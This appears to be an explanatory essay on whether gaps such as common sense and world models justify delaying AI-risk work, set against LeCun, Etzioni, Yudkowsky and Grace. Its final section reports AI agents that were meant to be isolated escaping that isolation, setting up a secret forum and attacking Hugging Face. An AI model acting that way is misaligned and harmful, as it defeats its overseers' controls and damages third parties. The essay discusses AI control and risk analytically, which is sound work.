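# Whether AI's missing abilities justify delaying work on AI risk, and which capabilities should trigger action

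## The two questions and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that would match people at most kinds of mental work. Some researchers think such a system could cause a catastrophe, for instance by escaping human control or helping someone build a biological weapon, and they study how to prevent one. Others reply that current systems lack abilities that general intelligence needs. They argue that a machine without common sense or a grasp of the physical world is no threat to civilisation, so work on catastrophic risk can wait until those abilities appear.

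The dispute involves two questions. The first is whether the gaps between current AI and AGI justify postponing work on AI risk. The second is which capability should make countermeasures urgent when a system first shows it. Answering one question does not settle the other. A person may think that safety research should have started years ago and still oppose any limit on AI development until a model can, say, break into a power grid unaided. Someone else may see no reason to act today but be unable to name the event that would change her mind, so she could go on waiting indefinitely.

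Governments face a version of the same problem. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly and evidence about their effects comes slowly, so a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave the public exposed.

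### What the terms mean

Bengio and colleagues define AGI as a system at least as good as people at all, or almost all, cognitive tasks, such as analysing data, writing and programming. A single system that could prepare a company's accounts, translate a novel and plan a chemistry experiment, each as well as a trained person, would come close to meeting this definition.

Other definitions set different standards. Hendrycks and colleagues' *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult, and proposes measuring machines with the test batteries psychologists use on people. Surveys of AI researchers often ask instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). One survey's definition, quoted in Cremer and Whittlestone's *Artificial Canaries* (2021), requires unaided machines to do every task better and at lower cost than human workers. *AI Must Embrace Specialization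 via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to definitions built on cognitive tasks because they leave out physical ones such as walking. These differences affect estimates of when AGI will arrive. A researcher who counts plumbing among the tasks will probably expect AGI later than one who counts only desk work, even if they agree about what existing machines can do.

Deep learning is the method behind most of today's leading AI systems. Programmers pass large numbers of examples through a network of simple computing units arranged in layers, and a training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections between units to reduce the network's mistakes. A network trained on enough photographs of faces can pick out the face in a new photograph, even though nobody wrote rules describing what a face looks like. A large language model (LLM) is a deep-learning model trained on large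 amounts of text to write, translate or summarise. ChatGPT runs on LLMs.

A gap is an ability that, in some researcher's view, AGI needs and current systems lack. One candidate is common sense, the everyday knowledge and inference about objects, people and causes that nearly all adults share. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) gives the example that touching a hot stove will burn you. According to *Commonsense Knowledge in Wikidata* (2020), it is common sense that houses have rooms, but not that the palace of Versailles has 700 of them, because the second fact concerns one particular building and most people could not be expected to know it. However, *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (2024) compares the definitions in earlier research and finds no systematic list of features that would separate common sense from other knowledge.

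The other candidate is a world model, an internal representation of how an environment works that lets a system predict the results of actions. *K-PWM* (2026), a paper on world models for controlling machines, gives the example of a child who expects a scolding for breaking a vase. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes the core of a world model as estimating P(s′ | s, a), the probability of a next state s′ given the current state s and an action a. A system with a good estimate can compare the predicted results of several actions and choose the best one before acting.

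Beyond this core, the definition of a world model is unsettled, according to *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of work on robots that handle objects. Some researchers reserve the term for systems that generate video of what will happen next, and others for systems that predict only a compressed internal description of it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, distinguishes two views of what a world model is mainly for. One is understanding the present situation, by working out which objects, relations and causes produced the sensor data. The other is prediction, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, puts predictive models of this sort at the centre of reasoning and action. A system can do well by one standard and badly by the other. A video generator might produce a lifelike clip of a glass falling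 off a table and still be little use for deciding where a robot should put its hand.

A trigger is an observable capability that people agree in advance will prompt a stated action. For example, a developer might promise that once a model can break into a bank's network without human help, nobody outside the company will get access to it until certain safeguards work. Such promises are called if-then commitments. As Karnofsky (2024) describes them for the Carnegie Endowment, they include delaying deployment if necessary.

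A canary is a milestone in AI progress that someone proposes as an early warning of more powerful systems. The name comes from the birds that miners used to detect bad air. Cremer and Whittlestone look for canaries among the milestones on which many later ones depend. A canary doesn't oblige anyone to act unless people attach an action to it beforehand, which makes it a trigger. Many proposed canaries are gaps in AI's abilities, such as common sense, but a trigger can also be a dangerous capability, an ability defined by the harm it enables, such as the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks.

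### Three kinds of countermeasure

"Work on AI risk" covers research, preparation and restriction, which have very different costs. Research means looking for methods that do not yet exist, such as ways to read what a model is computing or to make it pursue the aims its developers intended. Preparation means getting protective measures and institutions working before they are needed. For example, companies test models for dangerous abilities and guard them against theft, while governments strengthen critical infrastructure, train staff and set up channels for reporting incidents. Restriction means limiting what developers may build or release, up to a pause on development.

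Of these, research usually has the fewest drawbacks and restriction the most, because limiting powerful models also holds back their use in medicine, science and education. A reason to delay restriction may therefore not justify delaying research. For example, a legislator who fears that an early law would entrench the wrong rule has grounds to hold off on the law, but not to cut off research that could improve the eventual law.

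The reverse can happen too. If AGI has a design nobody can now foresee, research on the internal workings of today's models may not apply to it, but a hospital that can keep running through a cyberattack will be useful whatever the design. So "AI risk can wait" combines at least three separate claims, and someone can accept one while rejecting the others.

### The argument for delay in five premises

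In the full argument below, X stands for the missing ability, such as common sense or a world model.

1. Current systems lack X.
2. Systems without X cannot cause the feared harm.
3. X is far off.
4. Once X appears, enough time will remain to prepare.
5. Work done before then is mostly wasted.

The conclusion is that work on AI risk can wait until X appears.

Premise 1 does not support this conclusion by itself. A ten-month-old baby cannot walk, but it does not follow that her parents can put off fitting a gate at the top of the stairs. She can already crawl, which is enough for her to fall down them. She may walk next week. The gate may take longer to arrive than she takes to get from her first steps to the staircase. A gate fitted a month early will still work. These four points are all consistent with her being unable to walk, and each is an objection to one of the other four premises.

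Two of those four premises, that harm requires X and that enough time will remain once X appears, together imply that waiting is safe, even if X arrives next year. Waiting could still be the worse choice if early work were useful and inexpensive, so the argument also needs the claim that such work is mostly wasted. The remoteness of X mainly determines how much a delay would save, because ten years of unnecessary research cost more than one.

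The answers also depend on the countermeasure. The claim that a countermeasure is wasteful is most plausible for research into systems whose design nobody knows, and least plausible for measures that protect a power grid from all kinds of attackers. Anyone who defends delaying all three kinds of countermeasure has to defend premises 4 and 5 for each.

### Warning time and preparation time

Premise 4 rests on a comparison between two lengths of time. Warning time is the time between people seeing the trigger and the arrival of the danger it warns of. Preparation time is the time that countermeasures need before they work. If work begins only when the trigger appears, the countermeasures are ready one preparation time later and the danger arrives one warning time later. Waiting is therefore safe only if

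warning time ≥ preparation time.

Meeting this condition does not guarantee safety. People who see the trigger must also believe it has occurred and act at once, and each month they spend arguing about it shortens the warning time. If premise 2 is false, the harm can arrive before X does, so the warning time may even be negative. Cremer and Whittlestone write that governments face a related difficulty, because the effects of a technology are hard to foresee before its release, and after release some of the harm may already have happened.

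How soon the trigger comes does not affect whether people who wait for it will finish in time. Suppose, for illustration, that countermeasures take ten years and the danger arrives four years after the trigger. People who wait for the trigger will then finish six years too late, whether it comes in 2030 or 2060. A long interval before the trigger helps only those who start work during it. They could start now or on a date chosen in advance, but to choose that date safely they would need a forecast of the danger that they could trust.

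In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that when to start worrying about a problem depends on both when it will arrive and how long a solution will take. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he writes, nobody would wait until 2068 to act, since nobody can say beforehand how long a defence would take. The asteroid's arrival date is known, but with AI both the arrival date and the time needed for a solution are uncertain.

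Even a reliable warning may come too late to be useful. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* makes this point in reply to an AI researcher who expects "ample time" once the first warning signs, or "canaries", appear. It uses the example of pandemics. A small local epidemic reliably comes before a worldwide one, but a government that waits for the local epidemic before funding its disease-control agency has still started late.

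Some countermeasures take longer to prepare than others. A company can withhold a finished model almost as soon as it decides to. A new regulator needs a law, a budget and staff, and an unsolved research problem has no timetable. Two years' warning might be plenty for withholding a model but far too little for research, so research, the cheapest countermeasure, would have to start first. Progress in AI could also shorten the warning. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a period in which AI greatly speeds up change, and argues that society would then have to settle large questions far faster than its institutions were built to, with little room for long deliberation or trial and error.

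Researchers who would wait for the missing abilities accept all five premises. Those who would start before any warning deny that enough time will remain after X appears (premise 4) and that earlier work is mostly wasted (premise 5). Two other groups deny that harm requires X (premise 2). One wants action on present systems but doesn't expect AGI soon. The other would use dangerous capabilities as triggers, and still wants to see a trigger before imposing the most burdensome measures.

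## The case for waiting until the missing abilities appear

Yann LeCun is the best-known scientist who thinks that controlling superhuman machines is a problem for later. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. He ran AI research at Meta and left in late 2025 to build up AMI Labs, a startup working on the abilities he finds missing in today's systems. Hinton and Bengio have both come to regard advanced AI as a serious danger. LeCun agrees with them that machines will eventually be more intelligent than people, but he thinks such machines are further away than they do, and he doubts that anybody can do useful safety work before knowing what the machines will look like.

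### Safety work needs a design

At a press event in Paris, LeCun compared worrying about the safety of human-level AI with asking, in 1930, how to make a turbojet safe (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Nobody had invented the turbojet yet, he said, and engineers later made it extremely reliable. In his view, people fear AI because they struggle to imagine how a technology that does not exist yet could be safe.

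In a 2023 interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun said that it takes little skill to imagine hundreds of ways a turbojet might blow up, but real expertise to design a reliable one. He said AI is at the same stage, and that making it safe is a complicated problem engineers have not begun to solve because they do not yet have a good design for a superintelligent system. The comparison implies that safety work depends on having a design. To make a jet engine safe, engineers have to know how hot the turbine blades get, how much the metal weakens at that heat and whether the casing will hold if a blade snaps. They need a drawing of the engine before they can calculate any of this.

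LeCun's choice of 1930 weakens his example. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent on a turbojet that January and first ran an engine in 1937. An engineer with Whittle's drawings could have started on LeCun's question seven years before there was an engine to test. LeCun's principle still holds, because nobody could have started in 1900. But a design can exist for years before the machine is built, and most people will not know about it.

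LeCun expects safety to come from repeated testing and correction. He told TIME that airliners became safe over decades of fine-tuning, and that nobody would have built the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it and sent it over the ocean untested. He had made much the same comparison in May 2023 in the Korean newspaper JoongAng Ilbo's *AI에 인류멸종? 1초도 믿은 적 없다"…'딥러닝 아버지' 반기*, saying that AI needs the process of trial and correction that made aircraft safe over decades.

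TIME's editors added a note that the trial and error behind aviation safety cost thousands of passengers their lives. After a crash, though, people can still investigate the wreck and fix other aircraft. Trial and error works as long as people can survive each failure and learn from it, but they might not survive losing control of a system more capable than themselves.

LeCun argued in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that AI evolves gradually and in many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule over humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He added that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. If he is right, weak versions of any dangerous design will come first, and their failures will be small. Engineers will correct the design after each failure, so the most capable version will benefit from years of corrections.

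This is the best argument for waiting, because it explains why waiting would not waste time. But it also assumes that progress will be slow enough to leave time for countermeasures. Progress can be gradual, with no step much larger than the one before, and still get from harmless to dangerous in eighteen months. A countermeasure that takes five years would then come too late.

### From a cat to a ten-year-old

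LeCun has said several times what would have to exist before the debate is worth having. According to ForkLog's *Meta says AI fears are ‘premature’*, he told the Financial Times in October 2023, before a summit on AI safety in Britain, that it was very premature to discuss existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) until there was a system design that could rival a cat at learning.

In May 2024, a researcher leaving OpenAI wrote that people needed to learn how to control AI much smarter than themselves. LeCun replied that this could wait until somebody had "the beginning of a hint of a design" for anything more intelligent than a house cat. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* quotes the reply from a Wall Street Journal profile of him published that October. He told the newspaper that cats have a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, some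 ability to reason and a capacity for planning. In his opinion, the leading AI systems had none of these, and building machines as capable as people could easily take decades.

The 2023 and 2024 wordings imply different starting dates for safety work. The 2023 wording calls for a design that rivals a cat at learning, and somebody would probably have to build and test the design to know that it does. The 2024 wording calls only for the beginning of a hint of a design, which could be a sketch on a whiteboard, so a person who took it literally might start years earlier.

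By September 2026, alarm about AI had grown, and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, had called for developers to slow down. On 16 September, at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, LeCun responded that LLMs are very limited and "not a viable path" to intelligence like ours. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026) reports that he expects an intelligence superior to ours to emerge eventually, but not within three years. He thought widespread AI cyberattacks and AI-run bioterrorism were unrealistic in the short term, and that only an AI superior to humans could cause the dangers Amodei describes. This last claim is premise 2 of the argument for delay, that systems without the missing abilities cannot cause the feared harm.

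Two weeks later, Yann LeCun told Fortune that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blamed the year's hacking incidents involving AI agents on leaky test environments (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In Seoul on 12 October, he described a "huge gap" between systems that understand language and those that understand the real world. As evidence, he said that no robot can do what a ten-year-old does without any training, and that no car drives itself in all conditions, although teenagers learn to drive in a few hours of practice (The Korea Times, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

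His diagnosis has hardly changed in three years. In 2023 he was already telling JoongAng Ilbo that AI could not clear a dinner table and load the dishwasher, as a ten-year-old can. He still believes that LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence, that the missing ability is understanding the physical world, and that talk of extinction is absurd.

He now credits existing systems with more ability than he once did. In 2023 he said that AI models were "not capable of real reasoning", according to Gizmodo's *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don’t Regulate Us*. In Seoul he made an exception for mathematics and software development, and said that in other fields current AI reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. His reason for the exception is that code and mathematics involve predictable sequences, unlike most of what happens in the physical world. That may well be true, but it weakens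 premise 2. Breaking into a computer network is mostly a matter of software, so a system could become very good at it without learning to load a dishwasher.

His remarks about timing are also less reassuring than they used to be. "Not within three years" is only a minimum, and he may still privately expect decades. But a government that needs five years to set up a competent regulator cannot use a three-year minimum to justify waiting to start.

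### What JEPA is for

LeCun's list of missing abilities has also changed little. In a February 2024 interview, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Meta’s AI Chief Yann LeCun on AGI, Open-Source, and AI Risk* (2024), he named understanding the physical world, planning a sequence of actions towards a goal, reasoning at length, and working memory. He proposes to supply most of these with a type of network, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA).

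LeCun thinks a machine cannot learn about the physical world by predicting the next frame of a video, the way an LLM learns by predicting the next word. He said at a 2025 symposium in Seoul, covered in ZDNet Korea's *얀 르쿤 "5년 내 LLM 한계…AI의 다음 혁명은 월드 모델* (2025), that reality has countless variables, so a system that tries to predict every detail tends to produce a blur. For example, a camera on the front of a car records the movement of each leaf on the roadside trees. Nobody can predict that movement, and the driver can ignore it when predicting whether the van ahead will brake.

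JEPA instead predicts an abstract description of the scene. Suppose the system observes x now and y a moment later, with an action a in between. An encoder network describes each observation as a list of numbers, s(x) and s(y). A predictor network then uses s(x) and a to compute ŝ(y), a guess at s(y). Training adjusts both networks to reduce the distance between ŝ(y) and s(y). Because the error is a distance between descriptions rather than images, the encoder can leave out the leaves and keep the van.

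If the encoder gave every scene the same description, the predictor would never make a mistake, but the system would have learned nothing. Training therefore has to include something that keeps the descriptions of different scenes distinct. LeCun compares the abstraction to how physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking each molecule.

A trained predictor is a world model as defined earlier, so the system can use it to plan sequences of actions towards a goal. Persistent memory would require another component to store what the system has learned about its surroundings.

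The same procedure is LeCun's reason for thinking that such machines will be steerable. He told TIME that engineers can hard-wire objectives into a system so that "by construction" it cannot produce an output that violates its guardrails. In a planning system this could work roughly as follows. Each plan gets a cost, C, that falls as the predicted result comes closer to the goal. Each predicted state along the way also gets a guardrail score, G, that rises above zero if the state is forbidden. The system then looks for the plan with

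the lowest C, among plans for which G ≤ 0 at every step.

If a robot carrying a kitchen knife to the table has a guardrail that forbids bringing the blade within half a metre of a person, it checks its plans before moving and rejects any that would bring the blade that close. LLMs have no such built-in check. Developers fine-tune them to avoid dangerous answers, which makes those answers less likely but doesn't rule them out.

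The guarantee only covers what the system predicts and what the guardrail measures. If the world model fails to predict that the child will run into the kitchen, the robot may choose a plan that satisfies every guardrail and still hurts her. It may also keep the knife away from her but spill boiling soup, if no guardrail covers that. LeCun admits that somebody has to design the guardrails, but he thinks this is easier than people claim because it resembles writing laws for people. Lawmakers have long experience of writing laws, but they have spent much of that time closing loopholes.

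JEPA may already meet one version of LeCun's own condition. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to build world models, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), and he hopes the approach will lead to systems that plan, reason and "perhaps" reach human intelligence. A named architecture with that much funding looks a lot like the beginning of a hint of a design. Under the 2023 wording, he could fairly answer that no JEPA system yet learns as well as a cat. Under the 2024 wording, safety research on this kind of machine can begin now, and his guardrail proposal is already an example of it. Alliancy's report of the Sciences Po lecture ends by suggesting that the world models he plans to build seem to be the ones people should worry about.

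In Seoul, LeCun also described world models as a requirement for safety. He said that a system acting in "the real world or the digital world" must predict the consequences of its actions, since otherwise nobody can ensure that it acts safely. This is a sensible engineering principle, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that systems without a world model are harmless. Companies already let LLM agents run commands on computers. If LeCun is right that these agents cannot foresee what their actions will do, they may cause damage because they lack that ability. He could reply that the damage will be modest and that better containment would prevent it. Premise 2 would then be a claim about the size of the harm, and someone would have to specify how large a cyberattack must be to count.

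### Rules that favour large firms

LeCun's separate objection to early regulation concerns regulatory capture, in which the firms that a rule should restrain shape it for their own benefit. In October 2023 he told the Financial Times that regulating AI research and development was "incredibly counterproductive", and that premature rules would only strengthen the big technology companies. For example, if every developer of a large model had to pay for a year of safety tests before releasing it, a company with thousands of staff could absorb the cost, but a university group that wanted to give its model away could not.

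Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reports that he soon accused Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of fear-mongering and lobbying to capture the industry's regulation. He warned that if they succeeded, a few companies would control AI. He repeated the charge in November 2026, writing that Amodei had always exaggerated the dangers "so that open models would be made illegal". Open models, also called open-weight models, are ones that anyone can download and run on their own computers.

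Amodei disputes this. In July 2026 he said that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (NDTV, *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*, 2026). His concern, which he described to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023, is that a developer loses all control over such a model after releasing it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it and cut off a customer who is planning an attack.

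LeCun would regulate AI products, through the bodies that already oversee fields such as health and transport, but leave research alone. He told JoongAng Ilbo that slowing research down would make matters worse, since people need research to understand AI and make it safer. However, product rules do not apply to a system that does damage during a company's own tests, before there is a product.

Both sides have commercial interests. Strict rules could protect Anthropic and OpenAI from competitors that offer free models. In 2023 such rules would have hurt Meta, which gave its models away, and LeCun conceded to TIME that working at Meta coloured his opinion "to some extent". These interests don't determine whether a given rule is needed.

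The regulatory-capture objection also has little to do with the missing abilities. A badly written licensing law would favour large firms just as much if AGI were a year away. The objection applies only to restrictions, since paying for research on how neural networks work or helping a hospital back up its records doesn't give any firm control of a market.

### Etzioni's canaries

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, argued for waiting until warning signs appear that anybody could observe. LeCun waits instead for a design, which a company might keep private. Etzioni made his case in "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization", published in MIT Technology Review in February 2020. *Response to Oren Etzioni* reproduces the full article, interspersed with a critic's comments.

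He first ruled out some possible warning signs. He excluded victories at games such as Go because people had done most of the work by framing the problem and designing the solution, and they needed years to adapt a success to the next task. He also excluded the Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell it from a human in conversation. A machine that passed would already have human-level intelligence, so the test would give no advance notice.

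Etzioni's first canary, or warning sign, was a machine that formulates its own learning problems. A teenager who wants to depend less on her parents, for example, decides to learn to drive, notices that she is bad at parallel parking and works on that. Etzioni wrote that machines did not do this. They did only "the last mile of learning", after engineers had chosen the task and prepared the examples.

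He also proposed as a canary self-driving cars that drive as well as people, because driving requires life-and-death decisions around unpredictable pedestrians and other drivers. Another canary was an AI doctor that could interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues. Software could already analyse medical images with superhuman accuracy, but that was only a small part of a doctor's job.

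Etzioni's remaining canary was a limited Turing test. He told Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do. Alexa answered, "I don't know that one." The question is based on the Winograd schema, a puzzle in which readers need common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Here "it" means the trophy, but if "large" were changed to "small", "it" would mean the bag. Etzioni found it hard to believe that a machine that couldn't tell what "it" meant was about to take over the world. He would take it as a warning when Alexa could hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic, which chatbots now do every day.

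Etzioni wrote that if a canary died, there would be "ample time" before human-level AI to design off-switches and agree on red lines that AI must not cross. He did not argue directly for this claim, which is premise 4, but his remarks about games suggest a reason for it. If each advance takes a team of specialists years of work, one success will not quickly lead to the rest, and AGI will come long after the first canary dies.

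That reasoning fails for the canary at the top of his list, a machine that formulates its own learning problems. He says progress was slow because people had to frame every problem for machines, and this one would remove that cause. It could leave less time to prepare than any of his other canaries, and the years that earlier advances took would be a poor guide to how much warning to expect.

Etzioni anticipated another argument for starting early, that a catastrophe is worth planning for however unlikely it is. He compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should live as a Christian because even a small chance of eternal hell outweighs any earthly sacrifice. He objected that one can equally imagine a god who sends people to hell for every Christian act, so infinite stakes can justify opposite conclusions. This is a good reply to people who rely only on the size of the disaster,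 but not to someone who thinks AGI is at least as likely to arrive soon as her house is to burn down. She has the same reason to prepare for AGI as she has to buy insurance.

He also thought early worry did harm. He wrote that, without canaries, talk of an AI apocalypse distracts from existing problems, such as AI's effect on employment and discrimination by software used in criminal sentencing and credit scoring. This supports a version of premise 5, that even useful early work on catastrophic risk is a mistake if the same effort would do more good elsewhere. The strength of this objection depends on how much the two causes compete. They may compete in a legislature that has time for only one AI bill this year, but a computer scientist who studies how to shut down a runaway agent would probably never have worked on credit scoring.

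Etzioni ended by quoting Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, who had likened worrying about AI turning evil to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars". Etzioni added that Ng is entirely correct until the canaries start dying. The comparison contains most of the argument for delay. Mars cannot be overpopulated before people settle there. Settlement is far off, everyone on Earth would see it happen, and the population would take generations to grow. A housing policy written for Mars today would be useless to the people who eventually lived there.

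The dispute is over whether AI resembles Mars in these respects. Pregnancy takes nine months and childhood takes years, so people know roughly how fast a human population can grow. Nobody knows of a similar limit on how fast AI can improve.

### "There is no threat" and "we shall see the threat and stop"

People who want to wait often claim both that AI poses no threat to humanity and that, if it did, we would notice in time and stop. These claims rest on different premises and justify different amounts of delay.

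Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, makes the strongest version of the first claim. He puts the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%, according to *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026). Taken literally, this means that no AI will ever cause the feared harm, with or without common sense or a world model. Anyone who believes this can justify waiting for ever without relying on premises 1, 3, 4 and 5, and has no reason to watch for canaries.

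LeCun also sometimes makes an argument that does not depend on AI's missing abilities. He told TIME that intelligence has no connection with the desire to take over, which he thinks evolution gave to social species with hierarchies. Orangutans, he said, are clever and solitary, and have no wish to dominate anybody. If he is right, this applies to a superintelligent machine as much as to a chatbot. But the argument addresses only the risk that a machine will want to take over. A machine with no ambitions could still help a terrorist design a virus, or do great damage while carrying out a badly worded instruction.

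More often, LeCun claims only that current AI poses no threat because it is not intelligent enough. This claim depends on premises 1 and 2. It does not cover what will happen once the missing abilities arrive, so to justify waiting until then, he also needs premise 4, that enough time will remain.

At the Paris event in 2023, LeCun said that AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". This claim allows that AGI could be near and that AI could become dangerous, but it requires developers to recognise the danger before it is too late and then stop, even if a competitor might carry on.

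The case for waiting is strongest for restrictions, because a company can cancel a project within days. It is weaker for safety research, because a developer who stops over an unsafe design still has no safe design, and the pause has to last until somebody finds one. If that takes ten years, every company and country able to build the system has to hold back that long. Safety research done beforehand would shorten the pause, so anyone counting on everyone to stop has a particular reason to want that research started early.

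## The case for starting before any warning

LeCun and Etzioni both expect people to recognise the danger in time to deal with it. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" that nothing short of a working AGI would get everyone to agree that AGI is close. If he is right, anyone who waits for that agreement will start work too late.

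### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students at Columbia University to fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room, then let smoke in through a wall vent and watched for up to six minutes to see who would report it. Of 24 students who waited alone, 18 reported the smoke (75%). Ten others each sat with two actors told to ignore it, and only one of the ten reported it (10%).

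Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three students, with no actors. If being in a group made no difference, each student would have a 25% chance of not reporting the smoke. All three would fail to report it only 0.25³ ≈ 2% of the time, so about 98% of groups would report it. Only three of the eight did (38%), even though the smoke eventually became thick enough to obscure their vision.

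Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened of something harmless. Each student tries to look calm while glancing at the other two, who look calm as well. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms turn out to be false. But everyone hears it and knows the others heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

He thinks people who worry about AGI are sitting in the same room. They say they are waiting for more certainty, but he suspects they are waiting for permission. As a test, he asks them to imagine that everyone, themselves included, gives AGI an even chance of arriving within a certain number of years and agrees on what people should do at that point. If they would then act without hesitating, uncertainty about the date is not what is holding them back now.

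The students' own accounts fit this explanation only in part. Those who stayed told Latané and Darley they had decided there was no fire and that the smoke was steam or air-conditioning vapour, though two suggested "truth gas". They may have been making excuses, but if they were sincere, seeing others stay calm had changed what they believed as well as what they dared to do. An AI researcher who says that AGI is far off may likewise believe it, partly because her colleagues seem relaxed. To change her mind, she would need evidence as well as an assurance that worrying is respectable.

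### Experts surprised by their own fields

Yudkowsky doubts that the evidence will look decisive even to experts. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and in December 1942 he ran the first one.

Yudkowsky chose these cases for their outcome, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. Experts have also expected breakthroughs far too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Yudkowsky accepts that people who say "fifty years" are sometimes right, but he argues that not knowing how to build something feels much the same whether success is fifty years away or two.

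The mathematics of waiting supports him, on one assumption. Suppose a company is drilling for oil and each well has a 1 in 20 chance of striking it, whatever happened at the last one. The expected number of wells still to drill is

1 ÷ (1/20) = 20.

If each oil well has a 1 in 20 chance of striking oil, the expected number of wells left to drill is 20 at the start and still 20 just before the one that succeeds. If the discoveries that AGI needs arrive like this, with one attempt a year, an accurate expert estimate will be "about twenty years" every year until AGI exists. A government that plans to start preparing when the estimate falls to ten years will not start before then. But if AI progress is more like digging a tunnel of known length, the estimate will shrink as the work goes on, and the government will get its warning.

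Yudkowsky gives two reasons why most experts could not see a breakthrough coming even if one were near. The first success will come from whoever knows most, so a scientist outside the leading project may lack the one idea that makes it possible. Experts also judge difficulty by the tools they have. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine", at a time when physicists split atoms by laboriously firing particles at them. A chain reaction avoids that work because each split atom releases the particles that split the next.

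He once asked a panel of well-known researchers, who agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two answers: a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles behind Etzioni's question about the trophy. The Winograd forecast seems to have held, since OpenAI's language model GPT-2 scored about 71% in February 2019. But the best systems reached 90% by the end of that year, so the same forecast over three years would have been wrong.

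### Why each milestone stays arguable

When a machine does something impressive, people learn about the machine as well as the task. Before 1997, some people thought a computer would need something close to general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. IBM's Deep Blue did it largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, which mainly showed that chess needs less general intelligence than they had thought. Yudkowsky expects this to happen repeatedly, because the first impressive tasks machines master will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. A sceptic can therefore answer each new success by saying the task was easier than it looked, and will often be correct.

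He also looks at what leading scientists say would convince them that AGI is near. Some want to see for themselves how to build it. Others want the work to stop feeling so difficult, or want a machine whose intelligence still seems magical to them. He thinks none of these conditions will be met until AGI has more or less arrived. LeCun's demand for a design is similar to the first condition, although "the beginning of a hint of a design" could come much earlier.

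His last argument is that people put off safety research out of habit. Those who want to wait until the field understands AI better will be able to give the same reason next year, when there will again be more to learn. He compares them to donors who always plan to give next year. Someone with a real plan to wait could say when each piece of work should start and how long before AGI that would be. Yudkowsky had never seen such a schedule. Etzioni's article, three years later, at least named the warning signs, but it did not say how long each countermeasure would take.

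### Acting without an alarm

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, objected in "Beyond fire alarms" (2021) that people often act on risks without an alarm. The history of the ozone layer supports her. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Manufacturers disputed the science, but the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

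However, spray cans were the easy part, because other propellants already existed. Governments did not agree on binding international cuts until 1987, two years after the report of the ozone hole. People seem willing to take cheap precautions on disputed evidence, but often want something more dramatic before accepting expensive ones.

The events of 2026 are a better test of the essay. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Infobae's *¿Puede detenerse la inteligencia artificial?* (2026), investigators found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had set up a secret forum, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Sam Altman called the break-in the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally". OpenAI and Anthropic backed a petition, signed by 1,224 AI workers, that called for regulation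 to buy time to address emerging risks (Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development*).

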